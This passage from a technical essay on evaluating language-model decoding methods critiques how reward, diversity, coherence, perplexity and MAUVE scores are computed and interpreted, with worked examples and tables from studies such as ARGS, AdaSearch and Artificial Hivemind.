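| Positive film reviews | Best-of-30 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 77.6% |
| Positive film reviews | AdaSearch | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 88.7% |
| School mathematics | Ordinary decoding | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.53 | – |
| School mathematics | Best-of-30 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 29.3% |
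| School mathematics | AdaSearch | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 42.1% |

AdaSearch never has a lower reward than best-of-30, but its diversity is lower on all three tasks. On harmless answers, it also scores below ordinary decoding on both diversity and coherence, although GPT-4.1 strongly preferred its responses. The mathematics results are the hardest to reconcile, because the reward nearly tripled under both methods, yet neither won half of its comparisons with ordinary decoding. Ties may partly explain this. AdaSearch and best-of-30 also have the same reward on mathematics, but their win rates differ by 13 points.

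The measured benefit of selecting for high reward also depends on the opponent. On HH-RLHF prompts, Mistral-7B with best-of-30 beat ordinary Mistral-7B in 77% of comparisons. Against Llama-405B, a model more than 50 times as large, Mistral-7B won 42% of comparisons with best-of-30 and 44% without it, so selection did not help. AdaSearch raised the win rate against Llama-405B to 74%.

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured diversity and coherence, but Collab's main results are an average reward up to 1.56 times that of the best earlier decoding method and a GPT-4 win-or-tie rate of up to 71.89%. The reward ratio, like the percentage gain for ARGS, means little. At the highest win-or-tie rate, Collab lost about 28% of comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless about 44% or more were ties.

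Tasks with checkable answers avoid most of these difficulties. Because a mathematics answer is right or wrong regardless of its reward, Yu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues could show that best-of-N did harm. Such checks can still pass an answer that the model reached by faulty reasoning, as in the karate problem. They also don't exist for much of what people ask chatbots to write, such as a letter of condolence or a short story. The practical option there is for people to compare a sample of responses, particularly those with the highest rewards, where overoptimisation would show first.

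## What do diversity scores measure?

Most diversity scores only count repeated words or measure distances between texts, so they need neither a reward model nor human judges. But they measure different things, and two scores with the same name can rank the same decoding rules in opposite orders. The n-gram score in the ARGS tables, for example, does not measure whether a second response to the same prompt would differ from the first.

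### Repetition within a response

Take the sentence "they are very warm and they are very light", which resembles the ARGS reply about gloves. With words as tokens, it has eight 2-grams, of which six are distinct, because "they are" and "are very" each appear twice. Six of its seven 3-grams are distinct, and so are all six of its 4-grams. The score is

$$\frac{6}{8} \times \frac{6}{7} \times \frac{6}{6} \approx 0.64$$

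Repeating a run of four words is expensive under this formula, since it also repeats three 2-grams and two 3-grams.

Experimenters compute the score for each response and then average the scores. If a model returns ten identical copies of a response that repeats nothing, every copy scores 1, so the average is also 1. This is also why greedy decoding can have a diversity score of 0.619 in the ARGS comparison although it gives only one answer per prompt. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) more accurately describes this kind of score as a measure of lexical repetition.

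The formula also favours short responses, such as the greedy reply about gloves. The published code for ARGS, deeplearning-wisc's *Alignment as Reward-Guided Search*, adds a length effect in the other direction, because it divides by the number of n-grams plus one. The glove sentence then scores 6/9 × 6/8 × 6/7, or about 0.43. A response of $L$ tokens with no repetition at all scores

$$\frac{L-1}{L} \times \frac{L-2}{L-1} \times \frac{L-3}{L-2} = \frac{L-3}{L}$$

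which is 0.70 for ten tokens and 0.97 for a hundred. The greedy reply would lose points here for being short. Two studies that quote the same formula may therefore disagree about the same text. The code also saves the average length of the responses, so reporting it would have been easy.

### Measures that compare several responses

Across-response diversity requires a pool of $N$ responses to the same prompt. The simplest measure, distinct-n, is the share of n-grams in the whole pool that are unique:

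$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{unique } n\text{-grams in the pool}}{\text{total } n\text{-grams in the pool}}$$

Ten copies of a response that repeats no n-grams score 0.1 when distinct-n is computed over the whole pool, instead of the 1 each copy gets when scored separately. Distinct-n takes little compute and is good at catching stock phrases, but it falls as responses get longer or the pool gets larger.

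Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in a reference text, and self-BLEU uses the other responses as the references:

$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}\big(y_i, \{y_j\}_{j \ne i}\big), \qquad \text{BLEU} = b\,\Big(\prod_{n=1}^{M} p_n\Big)^{1/M}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the response's n-grams found in the references, $M$ is the length of the longest n-grams counted (usually 4), and $b$ is a penalty for responses shorter than the references. A high self-BLEU means low diversity. Self-BLEU is useful for finding responses that share long stretches of wording.

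Both measures depend only on wording. Suppose a model answers a request for a metaphor about time with four responses of four words each. The table compares four invented pools of such responses, with self-BLEU calculated from single words and word pairs.

| Pool | Within-response score | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "time is a river", four times | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| "time is a river / thief / weaver / candle" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 4 |
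| "time is a river", "hours flow like water", "our days stream past", "moments drift steadily downstream" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "glove seven quietly under", "purple tax of sings", "window eats the nine", "because lamp never soup" | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

Distinct-2 and self-BLEU both give four versions of one idea a higher diversity score than four separate ideas, and neither metric distinguishes those four versions from nonsense. The measure of response overlap that Rashid and colleagues used for PARGS also compares wording, so it has the same limitation.

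Embeddings are meant to capture meaning. The mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A semantic similarity measure can, at least in principle, score "hours flow like water" as similar to "time is a river". However, averaging the scores across all pairs hides how the responses are distributed. If nine responses are identical and the tenth is completely unrelated, 36 of the 45 pairs have a similarity of 1 and nine have a similarity of 0, so the mean is 0.8. Ten mild rewordings of one sentence, each 0.8 similar to the others, have the same mean even though they all express the same idea.

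The effective number from the five-answer example also works for kinds of response, such as one kind for each idea. It is easy to interpret, but someone has to decide what counts as a kind. Very different distributions can also give almost the same value. Two equally common kinds give exactly 2, while one kind with 85% of the responses and six kinds with 2.5% each give 2.00 when rounded to two decimal places. Reporting the share of the most common kind as well helps to tell such cases apart.

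A compression ratio needs no kinds and no embeddings. One joins all the responses into a single file, compresses it with a standard program such as gzip, and computes

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}$$

Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher compression ratio means less diversity. The method is fast enough for very large collections. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) estimates that measures that compare every pair of texts would take 48 to 800 hours on about 50,000 instructions. Compression detects only literal repetition, and gzip detects it only when the repeats are within about 32 kilobytes of each other. A variant replaces every word with its part of speech before compressing, which reveals sentences that share a template but use different words.

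The most direct method is to have people or a language model name the idea in each response and then count the distinct ideas. Anyone can check these labels against the text. But labeling is expensive, and the count depends on how finely the labeler separates ideas, such as whether "time is an ocean" and "time is a river" are the same idea.

### How length distorts comparisons

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* shows how length affects diversity scores on real text. The researchers had six language models summarise 500 news articles and scored each model's summaries as one collection, so the scores measure phrases and templates that recur across different prompts. The n-gram diversity in the table is the sum of the shares of unique n-grams for lengths 1 to 4, so its maximum is 4. For the last column, they cut all the texts about each article to the length of the shortest.

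| Text | Average length | N-gram diversity | Compression ratio | Compression ratio at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 452 | 2.64 | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| First three sentences of the article | 76 | 3.04 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| Human summary | 52 | 3.16 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 summary | 55 | 3.12 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Llama 2 summary | 107 | 2.87 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| StableLM summary | 133 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 2.39 |

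The opening sentences appear more diverse than the articles they come from, but the difference disappears when the texts are cut to the same length. Cutting also changes which model's summaries are the most repetitive, from StableLM's at full length to Llama 2's at equal length. However, it discards any repetition near the end of a long text, and adding a system with shorter outputs means recalculating every score.

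The researchers recommend reporting length together with the compression ratio, its part-of-speech variant, self-BLEU, and a score for 4-grams that recur across outputs. They chose these largely because most of them correlate only weakly or moderately with one another. But a low correlation only shows that two scores measure different things. The study collected no human judgements of diversity, so it doesn't show whether either score matters to readers. One reassuring result comes from essays of almost equal length, about 370 words, that people wrote alone or with a language model. The essays written alone were more varied as a collection by every score.

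### Do the scores track differences in meaning?

Testing a diversity score requires texts whose diversity is already known. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) proposes a general test in which some factor controls the diversity of a set of responses, and a good score should correlate with that factor.

Their first test varied the temperature, with language models producing sets of ten responses at 100 values between 0.2 and 1.2. In the second test, crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, each with different content, then picked one and rephrased it five times. Both sets varied in wording, but only the original five responses varied in content. For each of three tasks, the researchers collected 200 such sets and checked whether each score could distinguish the two types. The table gives rank correlations, and its last row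 uses diversity ratings from ten people per set.

| Score | Temperature: story endings | Temperature: replies | Temperature: open prompts | Content: story endings | Content: replies | Content: open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

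Distinct-n follows temperature best and content worst. Because the content control has only two values, a score without ties that separated the two types perfectly would reach a rank correlation of about 0.87. People's ratings came close to that maximum on story endings but were much less reliable on replies, where even the best possible cutoff classified only 81% of the sets correctly.

Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes wording rather than content, because word-based scores followed temperature more closely than human ratings did. Rater bias may also explain this gap. In pilot studies, raters marked a varied set of responses as less diverse when the responses were bad. The researchers then told raters to ignore quality, but any remaining bias would have lowered the ratings at the temperatures where the text broke down. At temperature 1.1, for example, one story about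 a fire ended with "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was". The generators were also small models from 2019, so the conclusion may not hold for current ones.

Embedding-based scores also depend partly on wording. Tevet and Berant assembled 3,000 sets in which distinct-n had no correlation with content, and every embedding-based score did worse on these sets than on the full collection. The best embedding-based score reached a correlation of about 0.6 for replies in this harder group, compared with 0.7 for people.

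Later work has tried to automate the human judgement. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that diversity ratings from language models agreed with those of expert annotators 80.6% of the time. NoveltyBench (2025) uses a classifier trained to decide whether two responses are distinct. Given one pair that people consider equivalent and one they consider distinct, the classifier correctly identifies which is which 81% of the time. These results are much better than chance, but an error rate near one in five matters when a study compares decoding rules that differ by a few percent.

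### Why nonsense looks diverse

Random words rarely repeat, so garbled text raises distinct-n, lowers self-BLEU and compresses badly. This is also why top-p reached a perfect within-response diversity score at temperature 2 in *p-less Sampling*. In an embedding space, garbled text tends to lie far from sensible responses, and a clustering method may treat each garbled response as its own cluster.

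A small amount of nonsense can have a large influence. Suppose that sensible responses to a prompt have an average similarity of 0.8, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of the pool turns into garbage with a similarity of 0.11 to everything else, which is typical of unrelated texts. In a large pool, the average similarity becomes

$$0.8\,(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 0.11\,\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^2\big)$$

With 20% garbage, it falls to 0.55. The mean embedding distance more than doubles, from 0.20 to 0.45, without a single new idea.

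Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) point out in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that human ratings of individual responses measure quality but not diversity, so they don't detect a model that merely copies its training data. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts human text, barely penalises a model that occasionally produces something terrible. They combined the two by estimating how often the best possible classifier would confuse human text with machine text. A system scores badly on this measure if its text is poor or too uniform. Lowering the temperature to improve quality made the score worse because it reduced diversity.

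A more direct remedy is to count only the kinds that contain at least one good response. In the table of metaphors, the nonsense pool then scores zero. If $p_c$ is the probability that a response is both good and of kind $c$, the expected count after $k$ responses is

$$\sum_c \big(1 - (1 - p_c)^k\big)$$

This count depends on $k$, sometimes enough to reverse a comparison. Suppose one system produces three good ideas with equal probability, while another produces eight good ideas, each 5% of the time, and nonsense the remaining 60% of the time. After three responses, the expected counts are 2.1 for the reliable system and 1.1 for the erratic one. After ten, they are 2.9 and 3.2. The erratic system scores higher even though six of its ten responses are typically useless, because the count doesn't penalize bad responses. The count suits a writer who will read all ten suggestions and keep one,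 but the share of good responses matters more for someone who asks once.

The filter also requires a way to judge quality. If a reward model does this, its biases affect the count. If it gives higher scores to a conventional style, the filter may discard the unusual responses that a diversity measure should detect.

### Is a similarity of 0.8 high?

The difficulty of interpreting embeddings became central to a dispute about whether language models all give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and selected 100 of them. They sampled 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The average similarity between responses from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between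 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues noted that responses to different requests have similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this, with a median of 0.11, but argued that this baseline is far too easy to exceed. One such pair of responses is a blurb for an invented religion and a short text about a world with twice as much oxygen. Any two writers answering the same question in the same language will produce texts more similar than those. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also describes the 0.1 to 0.2 range as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

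Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison between two responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. They used responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared, and identified different ideas in two ways. For 50 requests, they clustered the responses' embeddings. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read 100 responses per request and assigned each one to an idea. The last row of the table gives Jiang and colleagues' figures for responses from one model, sampled with min-p.

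| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, same model | – | 81% | 61.2% |

A similarity of 0.7 is therefore about normal for two different ideas in answer to the same request, and between a fifth and a third of such pairs exceed 0.8. The labels are better evidence than the clusters, because the clusters come from the same embeddings as the similarities. But the labels have no natural level of detail, and splitting one idea into two moves some very similar pairs into the different-idea group, which raises that group's median similarity.

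Similarity also only weakly predicts whether two responses share an idea. If one pair shares an idea and another does not, the first pair has the higher similarity only about 73% of the time.

Pairs from the same model still passed 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. If different-idea pairs pass at the rates in the table and every pair with a shared idea passes, then 43% to 52% of the same-model pairs must share an idea to bring the total to 61.2%. The true share would be higher, because some pairs with a shared idea surely fall below 0.8.

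The ratio is still hard to interpret. Its numerator uses pairs from a single model and its denominator uses pairs from a pool of 43 models, so a model's style may contribute to the excess. The calculation also assumes that the 61.2% is a share of pairs. Jiang and colleagues' text describes it that way, but their chart's caption refers to average similarities. If the chart counts requests whose average similarity exceeds 0.8, the two percentages are not directly comparable.

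Another of Jiang and colleagues' measurements lacks a clear reference point. For each request, they took the 50 most similar responses out of 1,250, and these came from about eight models on average. The number would be close to one if every model had its own distinct answers, and about 22 of the 25 models, as in a random sample of 50, if the responses carried no trace of which model wrote them. Eight lies between the two, and nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 people.

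### What language models compare time to

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, the responses formed a large region around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 responses from each of 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The two-dimensional picture kept only about a third of the variation, so instead of using the embeddings, they had Claude Fable 5, which was not one of the 15, record everything each response compared time to.

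| Comparison | Share of all 750 responses | Share of the 617 responses with one metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.9% |
| Effective number of comparisons | 6.23 | 1.86 |

The shares in the first column add up to more than 100% because 132 responses listed several metaphors. All of these responses came from five of the 15 models, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in lists. The models therefore seem to have either six ideas or two, depending largely on how one counts lists. Counting every item is reasonable, since a person who receives a list does see several ideas, but the long tail of comparisons comes mostly from a few models' habit of offering lists.

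Both counts show one dominant comparison and many rare ones, rather than the two clusters described. The older responses from Jiang and colleagues show the same pattern, with the river in 90.2% of 2,150 responses and weaving in 3.3%. The labels seem reliable at this coarse level. A model that had not seen the first labels labeled 100 responses from each pool again, and its labels matched the first ones on whether a river was present in 198 of 200 cases.

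Responses about time are also unusually uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 assign one main idea to each of 100 responses per topic, across 12 topics. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the responses about time but only 23% of those about nature, and the effective number of ideas was 1.6 for time and 4.9 for nature. A study with a single prompt could therefore make language models look much more or less repetitive than they are. Newer models are not obviously less repetitive, however. Across the 12 topics, the average similarity between responses from the same model was 0.805, in line with the earlier finding.

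Neither study includes a human baseline. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people asked for a metaphor about time might also choose it very often. If 70% of people did, two randomly chosen people would both pick the river 49% of the time, which is within the 43% to 52% range calculated above for language models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three prompts, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A convincing test would need answers to the same requests, of similar length, from people who verifiably wrote them without help. It could then compare the share of the most common idea among people with its share among models.

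## What do coherence scores measure?

Coherence is harder to score than repetition because it depends on meaning. Researchers use the word "coherence" for at least three calculations, and a response can score well on all three and still make no sense. The calculations measure how closely a response resembles its prompt, how well another language model predicts it, and how closely each sentence resembles the next.

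### Three calculations

The coherence score in the ARGS comparison is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response. It rewards staying on the prompt's topic, but it is a poor check of whether the response's last sentence follows from its first, because the embedding reduces the whole response to one list of numbers.

Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, instead use the average log-probability of the response's $m$ tokens under a separate language model $M$, in their case Meta's OPT-2.7B:

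$$C_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P_M(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

The maximum score is 0, and a score of −1.39 corresponds to a typical token probability of 25%. A higher score means more predictable text. Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, equals $\exp(-C_{\text{prob}})$, so a lower perplexity means more predictable text. Some versions leave out the prompt.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* averages the similarity between neighbouring sentences. If $s_i$ is the embedding of sentence $i$ and the response has $n$ sentences, then

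$$C_{\text{sentence}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{s_i \cdot s_{i+1}}{\|s_i\|\,\|s_{i+1}\|}$$

This formula does not include the prompt, so it does not penalize a smooth answer to the wrong question. The score is undefined for a one-sentence response.

The choice of formula can reverse a conclusion about coherence. In tests on DeepSeek-7B, AdaSearch, the block-by-block search method, lowered perplexity on harmless answers from 37.8 with ordinary decoding to 10.7. Despite this large apparent improvement, neighbouring sentences became slightly less similar. On school mathematics, perplexity improved from 12.9 to 10.1 and the reward rose, but sentence similarity fell. This may be because a good solution moves from one quantity to the next, so its sentences differ, but the study did not test this.

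### Four test responses

Suppose someone asks, "Is it safe to leave cooked rice out overnight?" The table shows what the three scores should be for four responses, only one of which is useful.

| Response | Similarity to prompt | Average log-probability | Similarity of neighbouring sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it safe to leave cooked rice out overnight?" | 1 | Probably high | None |
| "Rice left out overnight is unsafe. Rice left out overnight is perfectly safe." | Probably high | Probably fairly high | Probably high |
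| "Put cooked rice in the fridge." (ten times) | Probably fairly high | Probably high | 1 |
| "Bin it. Bacillus spores survive the boil, and their toxin survives the microwave." | Probably lower | Probably low | Probably low |

The two scores of 1 and the missing score follow from the formulas. The other entries are inferred, since nobody has measured these responses. If they are right, none of the scores reliably detects the copy, the contradiction or the repetition, and all three disadvantage the correct answer.

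A capable model may well assign a low probability to "perfectly safe" after "unsafe", but averaging over tokens reduces the effect on the score. If one token in twenty has a probability of 1% instead of 50%, the average log-probability falls by only about 0.2. Repetition has a much larger effect, and it raises the score when it should lower it. If a sentence averages −3 the first time and −0.1 each time after that, because the earlier copies make it predictable, ten copies average −0.39.

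Su and Xu found a similar pattern for greedy decoding. With GPT-2 XL, its coherence scores on news, Wikipedia and stories were between −0.34 and −0.47, by far the best of any rule tested, but its within-response diversity was between 1% and 4%. Top-p's coherence scores were between −2.61 and −3.03.

Su and colleagues give another such example for scores that measure similarity to the prompt. Their prompt describes a reviewer named Buchanan who criticised a video game's controls. The beam search text repeated that the graphics were "too simplistic" and scored 0.605. The top-p text said Buchanan found no fault with the puzzles, despite the prompt's critical tone, and scored 0.597. A contrastive search text scored highest, at 0.626. It kept the criticism but turned the game into Tetris and mentioned a review by Tintin.

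One of the greedy responses printed by Khanov and colleagues shows the opposite failure. A person asking for interview advice has just listed call centre, restaurant and warehouse jobs, and the response is "What kind of work would you like to do?" This ignores what the person said, but the first two formulas would probably not penalise it much because it is fluent and on topic.

### Do the scores agree with readers?

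Su and Xu compared contrastive search with contrastive decoding, a different method with a similar name. Contrastive decoding uses a large and a small language model and picks the token with the highest score, which is its log-probability in the large model minus its log-probability in the small one. Like min-p, it considers only tokens above a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability.

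Four native English speakers compared the two methods' continuations of 150 prompts. They chose the text that seemed more likely to be written by a human, considering coherence, fluency and informativeness. The table shows their choices alongside average log-probability and MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of machine texts resembles a collection of human ones.

| Domain | Method | Average log-probability | MAUVE | Preferred by readers |
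|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Contrastive search | −1.39 | 84.1 | 68.5% |
| News | Contrastive decoding | −2.16 | 92.2 | 29.5% |
| Wikipedia | Contrastive search | −1.56 | 78.0 | 65.0% |
| Wikipedia | Contrastive decoding | −2.19 | 91.5 | 33.0% |
| Stories | Contrastive search | −1.61 | 84.7 | 67.0% |
| Stories | Contrastive decoding | −2.09 | 93.2 | 32.0% |

MAUVE turns every text into an embedding, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and compares the share of human texts in each cluster, $P$, with the share of machine texts, $Q$. For each mixture $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, it plots the point

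$$\Big(e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \| R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 (or 100%) when the shares match and near 0 when they do not overlap. A decoding rule can lose points by producing kinds of text that people don't write or by leaving out kinds that they do. MAUVE is a property of a whole collection. If researchers calculate it on responses alone, swapping the responses between prompts would not change it.

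Readers preferred contrastive search in all three domains, although its MAUVE scores were lower. Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not reflect human preferences accurately. They also cite earlier comparisons in which readers preferred contrastive decoding to top-p and to typical sampling, another truncation rule. Average log-probability matches readers' preferences in all nine comparisons, and MAUVE matches them in six.

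This supports the log-probability score less than it seems to. The readers gave one overall verdict, so their choices don't measure coherence separately. They also never saw greedy text, which gets the highest score. Su and Xu recommend looking at coherence and diversity together, which would rule out greedy decoding, but they made this recommendation after seeing the results. They calculated MAUVE on the first 128 tokens of texts that could run to 256, so loops that started later would not affect it. Su also led the work that introduced contrastive search.

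Su and colleagues collected separate ratings of coherence. Five graders rated continuations of 200 Wikipedia openings from 1 to 5 for consistency with the opening. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The continuations came from small GPT-2 models with three kinds of training, including unlikelihood training, which penalises repetition, and SimCTG training, which pushes the internal representations of different tokens apart.

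| Training | Decoding rule | Within-response diversity | Similarity to prompt | Human coherence rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Top-p | 0.94 | 0.577 | 2.92 |
| Ordinary | Contrastive search | 0.24 | 0.599 | 2.78 |
| Unlikelihood | Top-p | 0.95 | 0.563 | 2.59 |
| Unlikelihood | Contrastive search | 0.88 | 0.574 | 2.76 |
| SimCTG | Top-p | 0.94 | 0.584 | 2.96 |
| SimCTG | Contrastive search | 0.95 | 0.610 | 3.25 |
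| Human text | – | 0.95 | 0.644 | 3.70 |

The embedding score agrees with the human ratings better here than the test cases might suggest, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and 19 of the 21 pairs ordered correctly. Both mistakes involve the repetitive text that contrastive search produced with ordinary training. One is between two decoding rules on the same model, the kind of comparison that decoding studies normally use the score for.

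Similarity to the prompt may also not reflect differences in coherence that readers notice in conversation. On English dialogue from an ordinarily trained GPT-2 model, graders gave greedy decoding 3.28 for coherence and top-p 2.67. In the ARGS experiments, the embedding scores of the two methods differed by only 0.002. The models and prompts were different, so both results may be right.

### Why less variety can improve perplexity

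Most recent work on perplexity as a quality score concerns diffusion language models, which start from noise and refine many tokens at once. Researchers usually have these models write without a prompt and measure the perplexity of the result under GPT-2. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split this number into two parts. If $G$ is the distribution of generated texts of length $L$ and $R$ is the scoring model, then

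$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(\frac{H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, R)}{L}\right)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the generator is from the scorer, and the entropy $H(G)$ measures how varied the generator's texts are. Reducing either one lowers perplexity. If the scorer is the five-answer distribution from earlier and each answer is a single token, a generator that reproduces the scorer exactly has a perplexity of 4.12, the distribution's effective number of answers. A generator that always returns A has a perplexity of $1/0.40 = 2.5$. The second generator gets the better score, although it is further from the scorer and has no variety. The same arithmetic applies to the responses to any one prompt, so lowering the temperature can improve perplexity without making the text more coherent.

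In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) reversed the ranking of three diffusion models by changing each one's temperature by at most 0.1. They recommend plotting perplexity against entropy over a range of temperatures and comparing models at equal entropy. They measure entropy by the variety of tokens within each text, assuming that this ranks models in the same order as the entropy of whole texts.

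Franca and Tong built a generator that violates this assumption. It lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, starts again when it reaches the end, and produces the same 1,024 tokens every time. The table compares its output with real web text.

| Text | Perplexity | Entropy of tokens within a text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Repeated list of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |

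The list probably scores well because it appears more than twice, and GPT-2 can easily predict tokens in a sequence that has already appeared. The list's tokens are more varied than those of real text, so the usual check for repetition misses the problem, but MAUVE detects it.

Other scores share perplexity's weakness. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that any score that grades texts one at a time and averages the grades never penalises copying the best text. Adding token entropy as a second score hardly helps. *Open CDLM* (2026) shows that, for texts of equal length, a generator with only three different texts can match any other generator's perplexity and average token entropy exactly. All three coherence formulas also grade one response at a time, so they have the same weakness.

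Trained models show a milder version of the problem. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) increased the number of refinement steps in their model, RePlaid. At 512 and 1,024 steps, its MAUVE score dropped and its token entropy was the lowest of the models compared, yet its perplexity of about 21 was among the best.

A more sensible target for perplexity is the value for human text, which was 24.0 in Su and colleagues' Wikipedia test. Greedy decoding scored about 7 with ordinary or SimCTG training and about 38 with unlikelihood training, while top-p scored between 47 and 72. Su and Xu published no score for human text, so their table doesn't show whether −1.39 or −2.16 is closer to how people write.

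### Language models as judges

A language model that reads the whole text could in principle detect a contradiction or an ignored detail. Franca and Tong had four models compare pairs of texts with the sources hidden, then converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Three of the four judges ranked the repeated list and three other kinds of artificial nonsense below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, often judged both texts poor and declared a tie.

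Nine people compared the openings of texts from 12 trained models and of real text. The best judge, Nemotron-3-Ultra, had a rank correlation of 0.67 with their ratings. The published ratings give correlations of about 0.55 for DeepSeek, 0.52 for GPT-5.4 Nano and roughly zero for MiniMax-M3. With only 12 models, the true value for Nemotron-3-Ultra could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

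The human ratings are also a limited standard for coherence. The raters saw only 35 words of each text, which is enough to judge fluency but not whether a long text stays coherent. They ranked real text below the output of two of the models, while Nemotron scored real text far above everything else.

Model judges have known biases. GPT-4's verdict can depend on which response comes first, so Khanov and colleagues randomised the order. This prevents the order effect from systematically favouring one decoding rule, but the effect still adds noise. Judging each pair in both orders would show how often the order changes the verdict. Judges may also favour longer responses, or text that resembles their own. If a judge favours text to which it assigns high probability, its verdicts will share some of perplexity's faults.

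A judge given one response per prompt also cannot detect that a model keeps giving the same answer. Franca and Tong found that Nemotron's ratings tended to rise as variety fell. Nemotron ranked CoBit-M, whose texts overlapped heavily with one another, third of the 12 models, while people ranked it ninth. Neither study had its judges rate coherence alone, so the evidence better supports using model judges as a rough measure of overall quality than as a measure of coherence.

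### Is 0.526 worse than 0.544?

In the ARGS comparison, ARGS-greedy scored 0.526 on coherence and greedy decoding scored 0.544. Khanov and colleagues give no standard deviation or confidence interval for this gap of 0.018, so it could be close to chance or far beyond it. If the difference between the two methods varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented but plausible figure), the margin of error would be about 0.017 with 300 prompts and 0.003 with 12,500.

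Even a statistically reliable gap might not matter to readers. A straight line fitted to the seven rows of Su and colleagues' ratings table converts a gap of 0.018 into roughly a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But the line overestimates the rating of the repetitive text by 0.29 points, which is more than that difference. The line is also based on GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia articles, and nobody has checked whether it holds for chatbot replies.

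Coherence scores would be easier to interpret with two reference points: the average score for responses that crowd workers preferred, and the average for prompts paired with responses to different prompts. A gap of 0.018 would be substantial if those averages were 0.56 and 0.50, but small if they were 0.60 and 0.10. Researchers could then collect human ratings of coherence on a few hundred of the same responses to see whether readers notice the difference.

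## Do newer truncation rules improve the trade-off, and how can one tell?

Truncation rules newer than top-p are mostly meant to allow more variety at high temperatures without making the text incoherent. Min-p, the simplest example, uses a cutoff that scales with the probability of the top token, so it should admit many tokens when probability is spread widely and few when it is concentrated on one token. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the min-p paper for a talk in 2025, and it was the 18th-highest-scoring submission.

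Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options each).

| Temperature | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, plain | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
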